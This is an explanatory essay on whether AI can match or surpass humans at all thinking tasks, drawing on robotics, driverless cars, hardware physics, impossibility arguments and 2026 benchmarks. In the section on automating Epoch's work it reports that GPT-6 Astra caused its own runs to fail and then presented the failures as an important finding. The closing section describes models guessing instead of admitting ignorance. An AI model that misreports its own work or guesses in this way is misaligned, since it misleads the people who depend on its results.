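Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text. They showed it a few example programs in Python and gave it 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. It solved only the simplest, by writing one-line programs or making small changes to the examples. In its best solution, it turned a program that encodes messages into one that decodes them by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly as models of this kind got larger. Talkie had never read about digital computers, so this is a small sign that a model can pick up a concept from outside its training text, though it had examples to learn from and did not invent the concept.

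Later knowledge can also get into the training text through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. When Levine and colleagues asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested period-limited models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models' knowledge generally stopped at their cutoffs, but according to the paper, such a test can't rule out leaks. Even one leaked page about curved spacetime could determine the result of the 1911 test.

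Failure would also be hard to interpret. Talkie was trained on about a hundredth as much text as a leading model, or less. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which is still far less than leading models use. A model trained on so little text might fail because it was weak in general rather than because it lacked a body or new concepts.

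Another problem is that the test compares AI with Einstein. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), an opinion column, asks where that leaves the billions of people who are not Einstein. Almost nobody could pass the test, so a system that fails might still match most physicists. Passing would not show that a system had every human cognitive ability, which is how Hassabis defines AGI, because it might still be poor at other mental tasks. The test is best suited to judging whether AI can equal the very best human scientists, which is one part of the claim that it will surpass humans at everything.

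### Feelings and the nervous system

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, bases the argument from the body on emotion. He writes that the central nervous system lets people feel pain, joy and love throughout their bodies. He argues that a system without such feelings can't fully grasp the consequences of its actions, so any ethics it develops will be unreliable. He compares an AI that imitates empathy to a psychopath, and maintains that nobody can manufacture or simulate a nervous system.

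Stewart allows that AI may come to exceed people on almost every measure. His argument is about who should lead, and it bears on the claim about understanding only if people need to have felt pain to judge pain correctly.

People who have been unable to feel pain since birth offer a way to test whether understanding pain requires feeling it. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied 12 of them. Their estimates of pain from people's faces were close to those of other participants, but they tended to underestimate the pain of injuries when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. Experience evidently helps, but people can learn much of what they need from how others behave. AI systems can also learn from vast numbers of written descriptions of pain. Even if they could recognise pain, they might not care about it.

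### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Housework is a demanding test of physical ability because no two homes are alike. A factory robot can repeat one precise movement thousands of times, but a household robot has to locate objects, such as dishes, before it can handle them.

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The model takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction, and outputs commands for the robot's motors. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes. These recordings made up only a few per cent of the examples in the main stage of training, and the rest came from other kinds of robots and from images and text on the web. In the new homes, the robots could tidy a kitchen or bedroom over 10 to 15 minutes, for example by putting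 dishes in the sink, though they still made mistakes.

Performance in a new home rose with the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did almost as well as one that had trained in the test home. This suggests that a robot does not have to learn every home separately. The results also show that text and pictures can help with physical skills, though they weren't enough without recordings of robots in action.

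Late in 2025 the company reported that a later version, π*0.6, had improved by learning from its own physical attempts and from people who corrected it. Robots using it made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the work they completed per hour. Endurance helped because the robots could already do the job.

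Longer and more varied chores were much harder. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest, set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation and provided about 10,000 demonstrations to learn from. The winning team scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. A simulated robot has no worn parts or slipping grip, so clumsy hardware can't explain most of the failures. The robots also had to remember what they had done and recover from mistakes.

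The success rates of 65–80% for moving single objects and 26% for whole chores date from 2025, so the best robots of late 2026 are probably better. But most adults can clear a table in a stranger's kitchen almost every time, so the 2025 robots were far less reliable than people. If physical tasks count, these results show that machines had not surpassed people across the board by the end of 2025. They give little support to the claim about understanding, since a model that can explain what a dishwasher is for may still fail to open one.

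### Driverless cars

Driving is the physical skill with the most evidence from everyday use. In November 2026, Fortune reported on an analysis by Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, of more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The analysis found that through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

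In the same month, California barred the cars from its freeways. Scripps News reports that three of them had driven into an active construction zone on US Route 101. Another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, but its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

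The November ban was the second pause of the year. In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides to improve how its software handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Earlier that month, it had recalled about 3,800 cars because a software defect had led some to drive into flooded roads. The November ban suggests that six months of work had not solved the problem with construction zones.

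The safety record and the ban are compatible because crash rates average over all the miles the cars drive, and most of those miles are routine. A car that never gets drunk, tired or distracted avoids many of the crashes people have, so the body's limits do put humans at a disadvantage in this skill. Construction zones and police roadblocks are rare, and dealing with them requires understanding what other people are trying to do. CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, had counted hundreds of incidents by June in which robotaxis allegedly drove dangerously or struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated.

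Waymo's cars have bodies of a sort, with wheels, cameras and other sensors, and they have driven far more miles than any person could in a lifetime. They still have trouble with roadworks, which suggests that machines lack more than physical experience. But their record on ordinary roads shows that a machine can learn a difficult physical skill without a human body or nervous system.

Machines drive more safely than people on average where Waymo operates, but by November 2026 they still could not cope with every situation that a competent human driver can. Whether they have surpassed people at driving therefore depends on the standard. A human driver who misjudges a construction zone puts only one car in the wrong place, but Waymo's cars share the same software and its faults, so a regulator can have good reason to take thousands of them off a road at once.

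## Checking whether physics or mathematics stops machines short

Machines need electricity, cooling, and memory that can supply their processors with data fast enough. Mathematics also limits what any program can compute. These limits count against premise 3, that machines can match humans at each kind of task that takes thought, only if one of them keeps machines below the human level at one of those kinds of task.

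### Landauer's bound

Carlsmith used Landauer's principle to cap the brain's computing power, and the same minimum energy for erasing a bit applies to chips. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the formula for it in 1961:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary computing erases information all the time. For example, a circuit that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the answer loses information about the inputs, because 1 and 4 also add up to 5.

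Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and draws up to 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes:

700 joules per second ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second = 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules

That is about 230 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a 16-bit multiplier has roughly one thousand logic gates, each of which may erase about a bit, so a fairer estimate is that the chip uses about 230,000 times the minimum. Reversible circuits, which keep enough information to run backwards, could in principle use less than this minimum because they erase almost nothing, but nobody has made them competitive with ordinary chips.

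The brain is also far from the bound. If it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, on 20 watts, each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. That is about 7 million times the one-bit minimum and 1/35 of what the H100 uses. The comparison with the H100 depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP per second, the chip is more efficient, and if it performs 10¹⁷, the chip uses 3,500 times as much energy per operation.

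Landauer's bound therefore leaves machines plenty of room to match the brain's efficiency. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites a study of AI supercomputers in which energy efficiency improved about 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, chips would close a 35-fold gap in about 12 years, though the rate may not continue.

### Why moving data costs more than calculating

A chip has to charge and discharge a wire to send a signal along it, and a longer wire takes more energy. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper, but much of the data a large model needs is still on separate memory chips. Hennessy, in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a 2026 lecture, gave these figures from the engineer Mark Horowitz, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

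| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiplying two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 |
| Reading the nearest cache, a small memory on the chip | 10 |
| Reading the largest cache | 100 |
| Reading main memory on another chip | 1,300–2,600 |

The figures describe older chips, but the pattern still holds. Reading from main memory takes more than a thousand times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. One read can bring in several numbers, but fetching each one still takes hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. Brains avoid much of this energy use because the synapse that stores a connection's strength also uses it.

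Moving data also takes time. A typical language model has to use all its weights to produce each token. Suppose a model has 50 billion weights of one byte each. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it can read all the weights, and produce a token, about 67 times a second. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP per second. That is less than 1% of the chip's calculating power, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

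Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each user has their own context, which the chip has to read separately. Long-running agents have very long contexts, so memory is often a tighter limit for them than calculating speed.

### Comparing a brain with a data centre

The Anthropic–Amazon data centre in New Carlisle is one of the largest in the world. It cost $35 billion and has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips.

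| | Power | Number of brains that could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| One brain | 20 watts | 1 |
| The New Carlisle data centre's power per H100-equivalent | About 1,570 watts | 79 |
| The whole New Carlisle data centre | 1.1 gigawatts | 55 million |
| The world's AI chips in January 2026 | Over 10 gigawatts | Over 500 million |

The last figure comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, AI was using tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world's human brains together use about 160 gigawatts.

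The total is a poor guide to the energy one task takes, because a data centre serves many users. Epoch AI estimates that one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven in 10 seconds. A 1,000-watt oven uses 10,000 joules in that time, enough to run a brain for about eight minutes. If the answer saves someone more than eight minutes of thought, the machine has used less energy than the brain would have. An agent that works for hours uses far more energy than a single query.

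Electricity is also a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 1,570 watts continuously costs about $1,400 a year. The data centre cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or $10,000 a year if the equipment lasts five years. If one H100-equivalent could do the work of one brain, using 79 times as much power as the brain would add little to the total cost.

Cost and power would matter if each instance needed thousands of chips. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a case where controlling one robot in real time takes 10,000 high-end chips. Those chips would cost $500 million at New Carlisle's prices and draw nearly 16 megawatts, so human-level robots would be possible but almost useless commercially. A reader commenting on the essay estimates that a network with 100 trillion synapses would need about 100 consumer graphics cards to read its connections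 fast enough. Storing the connections at one byte per synapse would take over 4,000 such cards, although many instances could share those cards.

### Dettmers's case that hardware gains are running out

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that let language models run on less hardware, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that people who expect AGI forget that computation is physical. His argument has several steps:

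1. Each further improvement in AI of the same size takes a much larger increase in resources.
2. Until recently, chips improved fast enough to keep this affordable.
3. The performance that a dollar buys in graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, stopped improving around 2018. Since then, chipmakers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers.
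4. Better ways of connecting chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Developers therefore have one or two years left before larger models become physically infeasible.

The scaling formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, which Patel used to compare models with people, illustrates the first step. Halving the part of a model's error that depends on its size takes about 8 times as many weights. Halving the part that depends on data takes about 12 times as many training tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so halving both parts takes about 90 times as much compute. At constant prices, that would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $9 billion, and halving both parts again would raise it to over $800 billion.

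Reducing numerical precision is an example of what Dettmers means by a one-off gain. A chip can process roughly twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, and twice as many again with 4-bit numbers. The number of bits can then be halved only twice more, to 2 and then 1, and numbers with so few bits are often too crude.

Dettmers also requires AGI to do physical work, and he thinks that collecting enough data to train robots costs too much. He expects a superintelligence to fill gaps in what people can do instead of starting an intelligence explosion, because it too would need ever more resources for each improvement. He still takes current AI seriously, and wrote in January 2026 that agents should write more than 90% of code and text.

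### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, replied a week later. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. He argued that better software could get much more from the same hardware, because leading training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' computing power, and running finished models often used less than 10%. The models of the time had also been trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest ones.

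Going from 20% to full use would make training at most five times as fast. Using numbers with fewer bits can speed it up further. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that 4-bit training of a large Llama model ran about 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in the result.

Fu's reserve is real but limited. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so even a full fivefold gain would replace only one year of growth. Some of that gain may be out of reach because chips often sit idle while they wait for data. Dettmers himself calls calculating power useless if memory can't keep up.

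The two later discussed the question together. The notes to PodRocket's podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling* list new designs beyond the standard transformer among the developments to watch in 2026. This is in tension with Dettmers's claim that the transformer is close to physically optimal.

### What happened to hardware in 2026

AI chip sales continued to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, whose sales were not yet in the figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* adds that the total computing power of Google's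 TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by 65%, and more powerful models accounted for the rest.

These figures show that companies kept buying more computing power, but they don't show whether each dollar bought more of it. Heffernan cites a more direct test of Dettmers's claim, an Epoch AI estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar had risen about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, performance per dollar more than triples in three years. Dettmers could attribute much of the rise to one-off features, but the rise still contradicts his claim that hardware no longer improves meaningfully.

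Capacity to run agents grew even faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. Peak speed at 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold, while estimated capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Epoch AI models how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context in memory and adds about 1,000 more. The result depends heavily on memory size and speed and on the connections between chips.

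Most of the gain came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the peak calculating speed. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell GB300 can handle 8 times as many agent requests as the older H200. But in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the estimated throughput.

Dettmers was partly right about what would come next. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the new Rubin platform offers only about a 2.2-fold gain over the GB300. Spending may slow too. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They can't spend more than they bring in indefinitely without borrowing or raising money.

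Better software reduces the cost of a given level of ability even if hardware doesn't improve. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. An expensive ability can therefore become affordable soon after someone achieves it. This is consistent with Dettmers's first step, which is about the cost of reaching higher scores.

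Genewein and colleagues divide recent growth in effective computing power into yearly factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms, which together give about 11-fold growth a year. If hardware and investment stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computing power would still grow 243-fold in five years. Algorithms might not keep up that rate, since researchers need computing power to test new ones.

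Dettmers's essay is strongest as an argument that progress will slow. It does not show that AGI will never happen, because rising costs would prevent it only if reaching the human level cost more than anyone will pay. In the year after he wrote, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than typical successful players. He expected scaling to reach its limit by December 2027 at the latest, and that date has not yet passed.

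### The theorem about learning human behaviour

Some critics think mathematics rules out human-level AI however good the hardware becomes. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is **intractable**. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For example, if the time doubled with every extra bit of input, a 100-bit problem would take a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years.

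They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour under ideal conditions. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person does in it, b. The examples come from a probability distribution, D.
2. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that behaves acceptably in new situations slightly more often than random choice would. If 5 out of 100 possible actions are acceptable, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and her program might need to reach only 6%.
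3. A different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, uses examples that pair a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
4. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. She runs it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. If it finds a program that clearly beats guessing on new examples, a perfect program must exist. If it keeps failing, none does.
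5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is **NP-hard**, which means that a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. So Ingenia's method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" of human thinking. The low standard in the second step makes the result look very strong, because even a poor imitation of a person would be out of reach.

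Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the fourth step. Ingenia's method only needs to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof runs it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern a computer can generate efficiently. A method that works well on human behaviour might fail on those examples, and so fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

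Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, scrambles its input so thoroughly that no practical learner could predict the output from examples. The theorem covers both kinds of data. Like the No Free Lunch theorem, it shows that no method can learn everything, but it doesn't show that no method can learn human behaviour.

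Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out learning to classify photographs, which neural networks have done with ImageNet, a well-known collection, since 2012. Every step would still hold if the examples paired photographs with labels instead of situations with actions. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

van Rooij's side could try to repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour really is as hard to predict as a hash function. People can carry out complicated algorithms, after all. But they usually need pen and paper, and including their intermediate steps in the data could make the algorithm much easier to learn. A repaired proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit that behaviour.

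Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem more carefully, as the claim that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That version is compatible with human-level AI, since every practical learning method makes such assumptions. Guerzhoy has not proved that learning human behaviour is tractable either, so the question remains mathematically open.

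### Whether machines need a model of the mind

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a broader claim from their earlier book, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. In their view, human intelligence comes from a **complex system**, meaning one that constantly changes, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. They hold that mathematics can only partly model such systems, so no computer can reproduce what the whole system does.

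Their formal argument uses the idea of **ergodicity**. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example of a process without this property from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability:

- The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05.
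- A typical player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts, but the typical player has about 50 cents. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

Machine learning has a related weakness. Training reduces a model's error on past examples, and the usual guarantees of good performance apply only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because new kinds of situations keep arising. They accept that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, but that doesn't show that training will find the right network or that a fixed function describes intelligent behaviour.

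They also answer the objection that brains obey physical laws, so a computer could simulate one. They agree that the mind is physical, but argue that simulating a brain exactly would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and of everything the brain interacts with, which nobody can measure. This is a convincing argument against an exact simulation, but a useful one might need much less detail. Brains keep working while heat jostles their molecules at random, so their abilities can't depend on the precise state of every particle.

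A more basic reply is that a machine doesn't have to model a brain to match its performance. A program that sorts names alphabetically does a clerk's work without modelling the clerk, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without a model of his brain. Premise 3 is about results, so a machine can reach them by a different method.

Landgrebe and Smith could respond that chess has fixed rules, while a doctor or a manager works in a world that keeps changing. But doctors and managers don't have a complete mathematical model of that world either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains respond well to new situations without preparation. If a physical system can do this without a complete model, they need another reason to think no computer could. It isn't enough that a computer has no guarantee of coping with new situations, because people don't have one either.

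Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with unseen material will show that machines can't handle anything absent from their training data. The results of 2026 mostly count against this. AI systems did well on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, and the Navier–Stokes proof was not in any training text because nobody had found it before. Waymo's trouble with construction zones fits the prediction better. It is evidence that unusual situations are hard for machines, but it doesn't show that machines can never learn to handle them.

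### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that a theorem in logic shows that human minds are more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Kurt Gödel proved the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose rules a computer could apply, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that in effect means "F cannot prove G".

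If F proved G, then G would be false, and F could also prove that it had proved G. It would then contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means that G is true. Lucas and Penrose argue from this as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine could do all the mathematical reasoning a human can. Its output would correspond to some formal system F.
2. F cannot prove its own statement G.
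3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the human can do something the machine cannot, and no machine can match human reasoning.

The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. To know that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Nobody knows how to establish this for a system complicated enough to match all of human mathematical reasoning. Experts can be wrong even about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed obviously sound, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1901.

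Penrose replied that human mathematical understanding is reliable in principle, because mathematicians can recognise and correct their mistakes. But mathematicians who can correct their mistakes may still be unable to prove that no contradiction remains. Machines can also make mistakes and correct them. Language models often state falsehoods, so their output as a whole does not resemble the theorems of a consistent system. Turing had pointed out in 1947 that Gödel-style theorems limit machines only if they must never make mistakes.

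Penrose also proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps in tiny tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states there would last less than a trillionth of a second, far too briefly to affect how neurons fire. Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation, but nobody has shown that people can solve a class of problems that computers cannot.

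### Limits on all intelligence and limits at the human level

Gödel's theorem, Landauer's bound and NP-hardness can limit machines without giving people any advantage. Suppose the best exact method for planning a delivery route takes twice as long with every extra stop. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more stops in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. People face the same growth, so they settle for a good route instead of the best one, and machines can do the same.

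Weather is a similar case. Tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they ruin a detailed forecast after about two weeks. A superintelligence with the same measurements could do only slightly better. It could still forecast the weather better than any person without being all-powerful.

Evidence for a limit *at the human level* would have to show that a brain can do something no machine could do. Human brains show that physics permits human-level intelligence in about 1.4 kilograms of matter running on 20 watts. They don't show that silicon chips can do the same, or that engineers will find out how. But anyone who claims that machines must stop short has to identify what a brain has that no machine could have, and explain why it matters for performing tasks.

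There is also no obvious reason for a physical limit to coincide with human ability. Even if a mother's energy supply limits the size of human brains, as Dettmers argues, that limit doesn't apply to a data centre, which can draw 55 million times as much power as a brain. Whether developers can turn that power into greater intelligence depends on their methods.

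## Judging current systems against people

By late 2026, AI companies had systems that could settle famous mathematical problems but still produced office work that an employer would send back. Premise 3 of the everyday argument, that machines can match humans at each kind of task that takes thought, therefore held for only some kinds of task.

### Two long-open problems in mathematics

An open problem sets a high human standard for a machine, because everyone who has tried to solve it has failed. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit gaps has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same gaps has almost 2n. By choosing the grid's spacing more cleverly, Erdős got a total that grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much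 better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the largest possible number of pairs would be below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It showed that, for arbitrarily large n, the number of pairs exceeds n raised to some fixed power greater than 1. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. People also supplied the question and the published ideas that the model built on, but the model found an argument that mathematicians had missed for 80 years.

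The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, the hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and under the hypothesis this estimate would be off by no more than about 1.1 million.

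In the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, Zvi credits the proof to Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the version written for the proof checker Lean from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because the credit is shared, the proof is better evidence of what a model can do with a mathematician than of what it can do alone. However, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that people with no formal mathematical expertise prompted some of the year's other solutions.

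These proofs show that AI can do mathematics at the highest level, but not how often it succeeds. Companies announce the problems their models solve and have less reason to list the failures.

### Research calculations in physics

Testing a system on a fixed set of problems does give a success rate. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in areas of theoretical physics from fluid flow to cosmology. A world expert working without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would take considerably longer.

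One problem requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The solver has to find the right paper, rework its equations and write a program that solves them without failing at the end points. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day.

GPT-6 Astra worked without hints but could search the web and write programs. It got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

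Each agent took the test only once, so the scores could shift by a few points on another run. Some of the experts used AI to help solve their problems, so answers could have leaked into training data. No group of physicists took the same test, so the human standard is the contributors' solutions and estimates of how long the work takes. Even so, an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the experts made in their original answer key is performing at expert level or better in this kind of calculation.

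Calculation comes late in research. A physicist first has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into something that can be calculated. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, agents that have to propose problems dwell on details people find uninteresting and are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier, equally interesting one. They did not measure this, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

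### Work that an employer would accept

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could take over work at their own organisation, Epoch AI. They used 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders compared each result with a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI.

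In October 2026, the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the full standard on any task. The two models differed by 17 points on this test even though they scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

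Some of the mistakes were basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow.

The finding that no model passed any task depends partly on which tasks were included. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, their models will always fail the tasks that remain. The finding also depends on the standard for passing. In the November test, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, though not as well as Epoch AI expects of its staff.

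The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Fable 5, which is no longer the newest model, therefore fell short of the professionals on about five projects in six.

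### Judging research ideas

Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can recognise good research proposals. Claude wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters were strongly confident.

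Fable 5 picked the proposal that the researchers preferred in 60% of the pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that another researcher would pick it in 77%. Someone who chose by tossing a coin 92 times would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so even Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from luck. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

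The human figure partly reflects how the test was made. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions, and it rose to 77% after Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which would have produced the best research, so TASTE does not show that the models' choices are worse, only that models do not share experienced researchers' preferences.

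### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it does not answer correctly, including those it declines. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, its rate is 50%.

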